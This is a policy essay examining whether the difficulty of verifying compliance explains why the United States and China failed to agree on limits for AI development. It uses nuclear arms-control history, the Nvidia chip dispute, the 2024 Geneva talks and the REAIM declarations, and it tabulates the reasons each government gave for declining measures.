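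| Who | Objection in 2026 | Would reliable verification answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks | The United States cannot verify Chinese compliance | Yes |
| Sacks | The American lead is only six to nine months | No |
| Bessent | China will not pause | No, unless China changes its mind |
| Trump and his advisers | China may promise and then back out | Partly, by giving earlier warning |
| Trump | The danger is a hoax | No |
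| CCTV post | Washington must first bind its own companies | Partly, if China could check that it had |
| Chinese commerce ministry | Washington wants to monopolize computing power | No |

### Telling a reason from an excuse

A government that never wanted a limit can use verification as an excuse, so a complaint about verification is weak evidence that verification is the real obstacle. Suppose, for illustration, that a government is equally likely to be blocked by verification or to not want a limit, and that 90% of blocked governments would complain about verification, compared with 60% of unwilling ones. A complaint would then raise the probability that verification is the obstacle from 50% to only 60%. Suppose also that half of the blocked governments would pay for serious research on verification, but only 5% of the unwilling ones would. Finding such research would raise the probability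 from 60% to 94%, and finding none would lower it to 44%.

A complaint about verification is more convincing when the person making it says what checks they would accept. In 1963 the United States asked for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three, so each had at least decided what it would accept. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, took a similar first step for AI by calling for checks that would show whether a data centre was training a model, according to CBS News' *Rep. Ro Khanna says "international agreement" on AI is needed with China*. In his quoted remarks, Sacks doesn't mention any form of inspection that would satisfy him.

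Some opponents of an agreement do not want verification to succeed. The R Street Institute warned that the Treasury might negotiate binding commitments and "verifiable metrics", and said the talks had to avoid them "at all costs". Better verification methods would increase the chance of an agreement that these opponents do not want.

But Sacks could have had other motives and still been right about the technology. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI who had interviewed arms control negotiators, told Shapira in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the United States lacks the technology to confirm with confidence that China has stopped. Harris has no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty, since he expects an AI disaster to push Trump and Xi into an emergency agreement and wants the United States to prepare for one. He also thinks a formal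 treaty is a "non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it.

### What governments did about nuclear verification

If verification was the main obstacle, the two governments had good reason to pay for better methods. The United States funded such work while negotiating a nuclear test ban. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet-bloc experts met in Geneva and designed a worldwide network of monitoring stations. American underground tests that autumn showed that explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the experts had thought. In 1959 a panel led by the physicist Lloyd Berkner recommended a large research programme, and the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency began Project Vela the same year.

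Vela cost tens of millions of dollars a year. It paid for standard seismographs at about 120 stations in some 60 countries, and for satellites that could detect nuclear explosions in space. The first two went into orbit in October 1963, a week after the Limited Test Ban Treaty took effect.

Some of the research gave opponents of a test ban new arguments. In 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, calculated that a bomb exploded in a huge underground cavity might produce a seismic signal about 300 times weaker than usual. Edward Teller, who opposed a ban, publicised the idea. In 1966 an American experiment in a Mississippi salt cavity weakened the signal by a factor of about 70, still enough to help conceal a small test. The United States also had reasons to monitor Soviet tests whether or not it signed a treaty, so Vela is only partial evidence that it wanted an agreement.

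The clearest success was the treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974. The United States did not ratify it at first, largely because of doubts about verification. In 1988, in the Joint Verification Experiment, each government let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The two countries then agreed on detailed inspection terms, and the treaty took effect in 1990. Better measurement was only part of the reason the treaty succeeded, because relations had also improved greatly under Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985.

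In other cases, a successful demonstration changed little. In July 1989 American scientists joined Soviet colleagues on the Soviet cruiser *Slava* in the Black Sea. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, organised the visit with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. The Americans held a gamma-ray detector over a missile's launch tube and identified the nuclear warhead inside, and a Soviet team detected the warhead's neutrons from a helicopter.

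The experiment suggested that inspectors could distinguish nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones at sea. The US Navy opposed limits on these missiles, and American officials had argued that nobody could verify such limits. The experiment did not prove them wrong, since detecting a warhead on a ship would not reveal missiles hidden ashore. But in 1991 the United States accepted a cap without any inspections. It and the Soviet Union each declared that they would deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear cruise missiles at sea.

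American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together from the mid-1990s on verifying arms control and keeping track of nuclear material. The exchanges stopped at the end of the decade, when American politicians accused China of stealing nuclear weapons secrets. A congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox published its allegations in May 1999. Joint research on verification can therefore face the same trade-off between transparency and security as inspections.

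### What they did about AI verification

Neither government appears to have announced an AI verification programme on the scale of Vela. Either may have funded classified research, and some public work had government support. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes two prototypes, one by Amodo and one by the start-up Lucid Computing. Amodo is adding network taps to a rack of Nvidia chips and rerunning the chips' computations to check them. Lucid is testing verification devices on servers while a "government-funded red team" tries to defeat them. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo does not name the government, and both companies would benefit from more spending on the field.

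By July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the US government to support international efforts to control the pace of automated AI development. Amodo describes the letter as a request for government help in developing the necessary tools. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it, and Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism". The letter did not specify what that mechanism would be.

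Bessent ruled out a pause six weeks later. According to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress, the American proposals for the September talks included asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Self-policing leaves each government relying on the other's companies, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the United States can accept only what it can verify. The proposal makes more sense if the administration wanted cooperation against hackers and terrorists but not a limit on AI development.

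The Chinese side was also vague. The CCTV post suggested "joint testing and possible regulation" of AI capabilities that could cause serious harm. Joint testing would require a way to confirm which model the testers had been given, so the idea might have led to work on verification. The joint paper by Shih and colleagues discusses how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust, which shows interest among experts but no commitment from Beijing.

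Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, quoted in *MAD problem*, notes that data used to monitor safety is hard to separate from data useful for building AI. The article suggests that both countries could use the same measures of dangerous behaviour but keep the results to themselves. This modest first step would settle what inspectors might later measure, but it would not verify that either country was keeping to a limit.

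Money was probably not the problem. NPR put investment in data centres at about $1 trillion for the fiscal year, so even one ten-thousandth of that would be $100 million. A shortage of experts or a lack of clear responsibility is a better explanation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders' promises achieve nothing without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize the next steps. Officials may have cared about verification but lacked a department to work on it.

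Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the limited effort. The United States started Vela about a year after the Geneva experts met, whereas more than five years passed between the 2021 commission's recommendation and the 2026 letter. The limited public effort suggests that neither government made AI verification a priority. This is evidence against the claim that both wanted a limit and lacked only a way to check it, but weaker evidence against the claim that they feared inspection, since a government that expects to refuse inspectors may see little point in developing tools for them.

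### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

The US government was interested in one verification method, checking the location of advanced chips, but for enforcing export controls. The Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan, *Winning the Race*, recommended exploring these checks to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. Members of Congress had already proposed requiring location checks for exported chips.

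On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain the alleged risk of backdoors (hidden ways into a device) in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to the proposals in Congress and to claims that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence of any. In August Yuyuan Tantian, which would later warn about AI safety talks, called the H20 unsafe.

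This is evidence that access was a real obstacle. A chip's approximate location is one of the least revealing facts an inspector could ask for, yet a Chinese regulator treated possible location tracking as a security threat. Beijing would probably object much more strongly to devices that record what its chips are doing.

However, China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and a security scare about Nvidia's chips served that aim. The American proposals were also one-sided, since they would have shown the United States where China's imported chips were without giving China any information about American data centres. Beijing might respond differently to a device designed by engineers from both countries and used in both.

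The dispute probably made such a device harder to propose. Chinese officials had first encountered location checks as a way to deny China chips, so they had good reason to distrust the same technology in an AI agreement.

### Whether race talk creates the distrust

The chip dispute supports a stronger version of the framing explanation, in which presenting AI as a race helps to create the verification problem. For example, this framing could lead officials to demand more assurance, as the belief in a permanent winner did in the earlier worked example. Sacks's warning that "every month counts" has a similar effect. He described a lead of six to nine months, and a secret training run of 100 days would take up between a third and just over half of it, so even a short violation would seem intolerable.

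Talk of an AI race may also discourage people from working on verification. According to MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race*, Sacks said that Trump's directive to him was that "the United States has to win the AI race". An official who proposed letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres would have had to explain how that would help the United States win. If officials with this directive never ask for research on verification, the methods remain poor, and later officials can truthfully say that no method is ready.

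In a podcast published by Brookings (2026), Kyle Chan said the idea of a US–China AI race "flattens everything and oversimplifies the dynamic", and David Edelman agreed. If they are right, officials who think in terms of a race may demand more certainty from verification than they need.

Two governments that never spoke of a race would still have reason to verify. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is sufficiently confident that the other is also constrained. Even a friendly government might cheat after an election or a coup, or fail to notice that one of its companies was cheating. Argentina and Brazil still needed nuclear inspections after their relations had greatly improved, but the improvement made inspections acceptable. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear facilities.

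Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours international arms control on AI because it intends to cheat, while American companies would obey because their courts enforce treaties. Their parallel with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty is poor evidence of Chinese intentions, but their point about enforcement is more persuasive. Courts, journalists and whistleblowers would probably make a violation harder to hide in the United States than in China, even if the tone between the two governments changed.

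Officials may also talk about a race because they already distrust the other country. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, observes that both governments have come to see AI safety as a strategic issue while mistrust between them has grown. It mentions the rivalry between China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and America's Pax Silica, a group of countries cooperating on AI supply chains. Because the talk, the policies and the distrust grew together, it is hard to tell from their history which came first.

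An experiment could help show whether the distrust comes from describing AI development as a race or from the situation itself. Researchers could give officials the same proposal for a cap on training runs and the same facts about each country's capabilities. Half, chosen at random, would also read a briefing that described a race, and the other half would read one that did not. Each official would then state the lowest chance of detecting a violation that they would accept. If the first group asked for 95% and the second for 75%, framing would account for much of the difficulty. If both groups asked for about the same, the distrust would seem to come from the situation. Officials might answer differently in a real negotiation, though, because they could lose their jobs over a mistake.

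Changes in the real world are harder to interpret. Sacks supported talks in May 2026, when he was discussing cyber standards, and dismissed verification in September, when he was discussing a slowdown. The technology for checking had hardly changed, but he may have been consistent, since the subjects were different. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that American and Soviet nuclear talks had produced no substantive results before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, and that the two countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty nine months later. Fear of war had increased their willingness to sign much faster than seismology had improved their ability to detect tests, although the treaty still left out underground tests.

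Internal records would be the best evidence of whether verification problems prevented an agreement. The verification explanation would be much stronger if technical agencies in Washington or Beijing examined particular inspection schemes and found them inadequate before political leaders rejected a limit. If leaders rejected the limit first, or never asked what inspectors could do, the complaint about verification would look more like an excuse.

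## Measures that needed no verification and were refused or dropped

On 14 May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for seven hours to discuss the risks of AI. The talks required neither side to give anything up, so there was nothing to verify. Two years later, the governments had not held a second meeting. The difficulty of verification can hardly explain why the talks stopped, though it may explain why the two governments never agreed to cap training runs.

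Between 2023 and 2026, one or both governments also declined to join several declarations and did not take up experts' proposals for rules at sea. Their reasons are a fairly direct test of whether the difficulty of verification prevented agreement, although they often gave none.

### Seven hours in Geneva

Biden and Xi had agreed to hold the talks when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious at the time about an emergency hotline for AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

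American officials set narrow terms for the Geneva meeting. Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024) quoted one as saying, "We're not looking to develop a joint statement." The official also ruled out technical collaboration and any negotiation over "technology protection policies", which include the export controls on advanced chips. The Americans wanted to compare views on the dangers of advanced AI, each country's own rules and international governance. They also had complaints to make, and in CNBC Africa's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, an official said that China's rapid deployment of AI often undermined the security of the United States and its allies.

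Tarun Chhabra, the senior director for technology at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation, which included Commerce Department officials. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The Japan Times (2024) reported that each side had about nine people and that both stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war started by a computer.

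The governments published separate accounts the next day, and neither announced a result. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) called the discussion candid and constructive but said the United States had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry, in a text translated by Geopolitechs, protested against American "restrictions and pressure" and wanted the United Nations to take the leading role in governing AI. It also said that both sides saw risks in the technology and would keep working on what the presidents had agreed.

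Four people who were in the room later told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Center said the Chinese were professional and courteous but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage".

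Center was judging a failure he had taken part in, and no Chinese delegate has given a comparable interview. The Project Syndicate essay written soon after the talks is a better source on Beijing's view. It argues that for China the meeting was mainly about relations with the United States and only secondarily about AI. Beijing would not treat AI risks separately from export controls. Each side had set aside the subject the other cared about most, since the Americans would not negotiate over chips and the Chinese did not take runaway AI seriously.

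Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and also went to Geneva, doubts that Beijing was as unworried, or as uninterested in building AGI, as it appeared. He told the Los Angeles Times that China had fallen behind rather than chosen a different goal. If he is right, some of the scepticism at Geneva was a bargaining position meant to get chips, which still would not be an objection to verification.

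Several writers blame the choice of delegates. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans brought technical experts while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe the same mismatch. Asia Society disagrees about the Americans, saying they also relied on generalists. The published lists name agencies but few individuals, so they don't show which account is right. They do show that the Chinese delegation included the regulator that had written China's rules on generative AI. China therefore brought some relevant expertise, although Yang, who led the delegation, was a specialist in American relations.

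Verification could have become an obstacle at Geneva if the two sides had discussed a trade. Singer describes the idea of "chips for safety", in which the United States would relax its chip controls and China would promise stronger safety measures. The United States would have struggled to check that promise, while China could have counted the hardware when it arrived. But Washington had excluded the controls from negotiation before the talks, so the trade seems to have failed well before the two sides needed to discuss how to check a Chinese promise.

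### Why there was no second meeting

The Geneva talks were a disappointment, but contact continued. Sullivan says the two sides identified important risks that needed further work. He met Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, in Beijing that August, and Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* noted that the Chinese press release pointed to another round. The Phnom Penh Post's *US, China agree to expand military talks, continue AI cooperation* reported Beijing's timetable as "an appropriate time".

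Biden left office before that time came, although he and Xi agreed on their statement on nuclear weapons in November. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue. He said the team's attitude was "far more laissez-faire" and that it did not seem particularly interested. By April 2025 the new administration had not indicated whether it would hold more talks, according to *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*.

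Asia Society blames the lack of a suitable agency for this lapse too. Diplomats and White House staff had run the channel, so when the administration changed, the American officials left and Center's position disappeared. An agency with permanent technical staff might have continued the talks. But an administration that wanted talks could find someone to hold them, as Trump did in 2026 when he gave the job to Bessent, whose Treasury Department had never had a major role in AI policy.

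The framing explanation fits this period better than it fits Geneva. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times in May 2026 that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI because they saw a "winner-takes-all race" that the United States had to win by going faster. The Biden administration had also described the relationship as a competition, but it treated this as a reason to talk. "Intense competition requires intense diplomacy," an official told reporters before Geneva. Officials who believe in a race can still agree to talks, but the belief gives them an easy reason to refuse.

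Trump's team changed its mind within weeks. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find previously unknown flaws in software, and by May American officials were exploring an emergency channel with Beijing. Both governments had become more frightened of what AI could do, but no new method of verification had appeared in that time.

The wider US–China relationship could have prevented a second round of talks even if the White House had wanted one. Soon after the Geneva talks, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that the two governments could not fully separate talks on AI from their other disputes. China's protest in Geneva about export controls was an early sign of this.

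### Declarations that one or both governments declined

In 2023 the United States led a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorsed it pledged to use military AI in line with international law, with human oversight and clear accountability. *Challenges and Opportunities* counts 55 endorsers. China was not among the roughly 53 that Breaking Defense counted in May 2024, and neither publication gives China's reason.

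China had endorsed one promise of this sort, a non-binding "call to action", at the February 2023 summit in The Hague on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the next REAIM summit, in Seoul in September 2024, it declined a "blueprint for action", also non-binding, that the United States and about 60 other countries accepted. The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI* wrongly reports that China endorsed neither text.

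The United States also became more selective. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, it refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that China signed. Vice President Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could paralyse the development of AI and would hurt leading countries such as the United States most. He was objecting to regulation in general, although the statement imposed none, and a perfect inspection system would not have changed his objection.

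The United States and China both declined to sign the declaration from the third REAIM summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The Straits Times reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending signed it there. RSIS (2026) counted 40 endorsers three weeks later, fewer than the earlier summits had attracted. *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 endorsers, and neither country is among them.

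REAIM (2026) says in its opening paragraph that military AI could protect civilians and keep soldiers out of danger. Its 20 principles included human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, testing and training. Governments were to share information about their national oversight only "where consistent with national security", so each could withhold whatever it considered sensitive.

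Neither Washington nor Beijing explained its decision in the Straits Times report, but others at the summit suggested why few countries had signed. Several delegates said that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible rules but fear restricting themselves if their adversaries don't do the same.

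Brekelmans came closest to giving the verification explanation, since reliable checks would ease the fear he described. But he was talking about governments in general, and his own country, the Netherlands, signed.

Nobody could reliably check compliance with any of these four summit texts. China endorsed the ones from The Hague and Paris and declined the ones from Seoul and A Coruña, while the United States endorsed the ones from The Hague and Seoul and declined the ones from Paris and A Coruña. A difficulty common to all four texts cannot explain these different choices. The change of president better explains the American choices. China's are more puzzling, because American allies hosted all four summits, so it cannot simply have been avoiding texts from the American camp. More demanding wording may partly explain its refusals, as Afina suggests, but in 2023 China also declined to endorse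 the American declaration, the same year it endorsed the text from The Hague.

### Ideas that stayed with the experts

In 2021 the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on how autonomous military vehicles should behave around other countries' forces, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. It would not have limited what the United States or China could build. The two countries had agreed in 2014 on rules for encounters between their warships, and could have extended these to uncrewed vessels.

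As with crewed ships, the other side would see most violations at once. But it could not tell whether someone had ordered a dangerous manoeuvre or the software had failed, and a government could always blame the software. This is a small verification problem, but it could also be an argument for the rules, since an agreed complaints procedure would give the other side a way to ask what had happened. Neither government had adopted the idea by the end of 2026, although Horowitz, who understood the proposal well, had joined the Pentagon in 2022.

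Experts kept discussing similar ideas in unofficial talks. In the week of the Geneva meeting, American and Chinese experts with close ties to their governments met in Thailand as part of a longer series of talks, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). UNIDIR (2026), the UN disarmament institute, reported that participants at A Coruña discussed confidence-building measures for military AI and the work of a Track 2 dialogue between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution. The experts could evidently discuss these subjects for years without inspectors, but they lacked a government willing to put the proposals to the other side.

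Proposals for the US and China to tell each other about AI incidents did better, but the two governments did not agree on a channel until September 2026, nearly three years after Xi had seemed to favour one at Woodside.

### The reasons on record

| Date | Measure | United States | China | Reason on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2021 | Rules for autonomous vehicles at sea | Did not adopt | Did not adopt | None |
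| 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | Led it | Did not endorse | None |
| Before November 2024 | Pledge of human control over nuclear weapons | Made it and pressed China to match it | Held back until November 2024 | Suspicion of American proposals, and Russia's opposition to similar wording |
| May 2024 | Joint statement at Geneva | Ruled it out beforehand | No known position | Washington wanted only an exchange of views |
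| From August 2024 | Second round of talks, including an emergency channel | Let it lapse under Trump until 2026 | Offered a second round without a date | Lack of interest in Washington |
| September 2024 | Seoul text on military AI | Endorsed | Declined | None |
| February 2025 | Paris statement on AI | Declined | Signed | Fear that regulation would hold back AI |
| February 2026 | A Coruña text on military AI | Declined | Declined | None from either government |

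None of these eight refusals or delays has verification as its recorded reason. Four have a different recorded reason, and four have none. The records of the Geneva meeting and the A Coruña endorsements come from governments, while the evidence of China's absence from the Political Declaration comes from press reports.

The four reasons are not equally reliable. Sullivan gave two of them, one for the Chinese government he was negotiating with and one for the American administration that replaced his. The third comes from a speech by Vance that was not specifically about the Paris text. For the fourth, American officials themselves explained why they wanted no joint statement at Geneva, but that statement was the least important of the eight measures.

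If verification were a common reason for such refusals, it would be unusual for none of the four explained ones to mention it. If it were a reason for half of all such refusals, and governments always said so when they gave a reason, the chance of this would be one in sixteen, or about 6%. This assumes that the explained refusals are typical and independent of one another, which they may not be.

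Unspoken worries about verification could still explain the other four of the eight cases. That is unlikely for the Seoul and A Coruña texts, because both governments had accepted other promises that were just as hard to check. It is also hard to see why either side would have feared secret violations of rules about how boats behave near each other.

### Worthless promises

Defenders of the verification explanation can still reply that governments declined these declarations because a promise that nobody can check is worth nothing.

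Negotiators' conduct counts against this, because people do not usually bargain hard over a promise they consider empty. Before the Geneva talks, an American official told reporters that the United States had "negotiated very hard" with China over the wording of an unenforceable UN resolution on AI. The State Department also pressed China and Russia to match the US pledge on nuclear weapons. At A Coruña, governments became more reluctant as the wording became more concrete.

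A more careful version of the reply is that a declaration may do nothing to restrain China but still constrain the United States, where journalists and courts make a promise harder to break. Washington would then be bound by a promise without being able to tell whether Beijing was keeping it too. That would make verification a real explanation for the American refusals in Paris and A Coruña, but not for the Chinese refusals. This explanation also fits poorly with the Biden administration's endorsement of the Seoul text, since that administration faced the same journalists and courts.

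None of this applies to the Geneva talks, because what officials learn at a meeting doesn't depend on whether the other side later keeps any promises. MacCarthy and Schonander want the new dialogue to work the same way. Each government would share its methods for testing models, and neither would adopt a safety practice on condition that the other does, so there would be no obligations to verify.

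### Traps

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Whether this supports the verification explanation depends on what kind of trap they fear.

They might fear that the United States would secretly carry on after both countries agreed to hold back, which would be a verification problem because inspections would help. Or they might fear, as many Chinese experts did in 2024, that the terms would keep China in second place even if both countries obeyed them, which inspections would not change.

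The evidence points mostly to fear of the terms. In Geneva the Chinese complained about export controls, which the United States imposed openly. Some American advice would have confirmed that fear. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, as wanting the new dialogue to lead to agreements that would put "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Those terms could give Chinese officials a reason to stay away even if they did not suspect cheating.

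A government may also refuse harmless talks because it expects them to lead to harmful limits. If it thinks those limits would be impossible to verify, the difficulty of verification has indirectly prevented the talks. That prospect may have worried some Americans, but the officials who prepared for Geneva dealt with the danger more simply, by announcing before they went that they would not negotiate.

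American officials now think that the agreements reached over China's entry into the World Trade Organization and in the cyber negotiations under Obama put American companies at a disadvantage, according to the Los Angeles Times. The cyber pledge was hard to verify. Center drew a similar lesson from Geneva, and advised the American negotiators of September 2026 to have a way to "test, press and verify" anything China agreed to. This is sensible advice for future agreements, but in the same interview he blamed the failure at Geneva on China's priorities and did not mention verification as a cause. He also told the negotiators to remember that the United States "must lead in all facets of AI", which inspections could not guarantee.

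### Transparency and the weaker side

A weaker country may refuse to exchange information because the exchange would help the stronger one more. Khrushchev worried about this with nuclear inspectors, and China had similar reasons to worry in 2024. RSIS cited an estimate of about 500 Chinese nuclear warheads against 3,708 in the American stockpile, so a frank discussion of how AI might affect nuclear command could have revealed weaknesses in a much smaller force to Washington. Leaders of top Chinese AI laboratories have also said publicly that they lack computing power, and some have said that they may never catch up with their American competitors.

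Fear of exposure is part of the verification explanation, because it is a milder form of the trade-off between transparency and security. A country that will not describe its AI incidents by telephone is unlikely to let foreign engineers inspect its data centres. But anyone who defends the verification explanation this way has to give up the claim that missing technology was the obstacle.

The argument is also stronger for some measures than for others. A promise to notify the other side of accidents could force a country to reveal an embarrassing failure, whereas at a meeting each delegation decides what to say. Singer assumes that both sides would hold things back. He thinks they should not, for example, explain how they try to make models disclose sensitive data, or share biological knowledge that could make a model more dangerous. China declined the A Coruña text even though it allowed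 governments to withhold information for national security reasons.

Events since 2024 fit this account fairly well. Center said that having several capable models had made China more confident, and that its leaders now spoke more openly about risk. Singer points out that Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has tested models for extreme risks, with results that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called similar to his own company's. Greater confidence could have allowed China to be more open. But China could also have become more willing to talk because its own researchers had persuaded it that the risks were real, which is the change Singer emphasises. Neither change made American AI easier to inspect.

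This reply applies only to the weaker side. The United States was ahead throughout, yet it let the dialogue lapse in 2025 and declined to sign the Paris statement.

### Measures without a sponsor

Small measures may fail because nobody in government has much to gain from them. A treaty on AI could make an official's career, whereas a rule about drone boats would take months of meetings and earn little credit. Asia Society's account of fragmented agencies gives this explanation some support. In April 2026 the White House removed the new head of the American government's main centre for testing AI models four days after he started, because he had worked for Anthropic. The centre cannot control the release of models, and all its arrangements with AI companies are voluntary. An official there would have had little chance of getting a proposal to Beijing.

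This reply concedes that verification was not what stopped these measures. If a measure failed because no office was responsible for it, or because officials were busy with trade, better methods of checking would not have saved it. A defender of the verification explanation could say that officials neglected small steps because they expected verification to block the larger agreements those steps were meant to prepare. Verification would then be an indirect cause, but this argument needs evidence that officials reasoned this way. Sullivan's account of the transition suggests otherwise, because he describes a new team that preferred to leave AI alone.

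The larger measures had sponsors. Two presidents had ordered the Geneva talks, and the outgoing national security adviser personally asked his successors to continue them. The State Department and the Pentagon backed the Political Declaration. Several governments organised summits and collected signatures for the REAIM texts. The lack of a sponsor may explain what happened to the rules at sea, but it does not explain why governments turned down measures that others had already prepared.

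## Pledges and channels agreed without verification

The two governments accepted some measures that nobody could check. Apart from the Hague text on military AI and the Geneva talks, there were seven between November 2023 and November 2026, none involving inspectors: three multilateral texts, a statement on nuclear weapons, a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents, and an understanding about military decisions.

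Four of the seven pledges and channels were agreed in the year or so up to November 2024, and the other three between May and November 2026. In the eighteen months between, the US and China made no new bilateral agreements on AI. Nobody had a working system for verifying AI agreements at any point in those three years, so the gap must have another cause.

### Shared texts in 2023 and 2024

On 1 November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned that the most capable AI models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" to make them safe, for example by testing them. But each country was to write its own policies, and the declaration set no minimum standard for the tests.

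The next day a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, backed official testing of new models before release. Testing requires access to models, so China may have stayed out for fear of exposing its own. But the British hosts had planned some sessions for like-minded countries only, so China may not have been invited.

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which China co-sponsored. One clause calls on countries to "refrain from or cease the use of" AI systems that are impossible to operate in line with human rights law. However, the resolution is not binding and does not cover military AI. It also doesn't name any such systems or make anyone responsible for identifying them, so both governments could support the clause without changing what they did.

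The UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution in July, with the United States among its co-sponsors. It was mainly about helping poorer countries use AI, but it also called for a "non-discriminatory business environment". The United States kept its chip controls, which openly singled out China. This was visible without inspections, but the resolution's wording was too loose to oblige the United States to do anything.

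Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons in Lima on 16 November 2024. In almost identical wording, the two governments affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said both countries should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". In mid-2026 Asia Society still described the nuclear statement as the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries.

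The Lima promise is clear but narrow. It covers the decision to launch but not the information behind it. A president could order a strike because an AI system had wrongly reported incoming missiles and still keep the promise.

### A dialogue that only Beijing announced

A few days after Trump's May 2026 visit to Beijing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would start a formal dialogue, South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Beijing presented this as an official result of the summit, but Washington issued no statement of its own, according to Asia Society.

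The two governments also described the summit differently. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) advertised "historic deals" for American workers, farmers and industry. Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, writes that Washington gained deals it could advertise, while Beijing gained a doctrine. Both governments said they wanted a "constructive relationship" of "strategic stability", but Liu compared their texts and found that they meant different things by it. A standing dialogue on AI suited the Chinese version because it gave the two countries another subject to manage together.

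Asia Society takes Washington's silence as an early sign that the two governments were not equally ready for the talks. The White House may also have seen little benefit in publicising them. The presidents agreed to talk about AI despite other tensions around the visit, which Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists. The State Department had sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had accused Chinese groups of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges accusing a Californian mayor of acting as an illegal Chinese agent.

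### The September dialogue and incident channel

On 20 September 2026 Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York to discuss trade. The two teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues", according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism.

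The Treasury and a vice-premier responsible for trade were now in charge. As in Geneva, neither government gave the lead to its arms control officials. Asia Society considers the State Department's arms control bureau the natural choice to handle that side of any AI talks. A government preparing to negotiate a limit would presumably want such officials in a prominent role, because they have experience with inspections.

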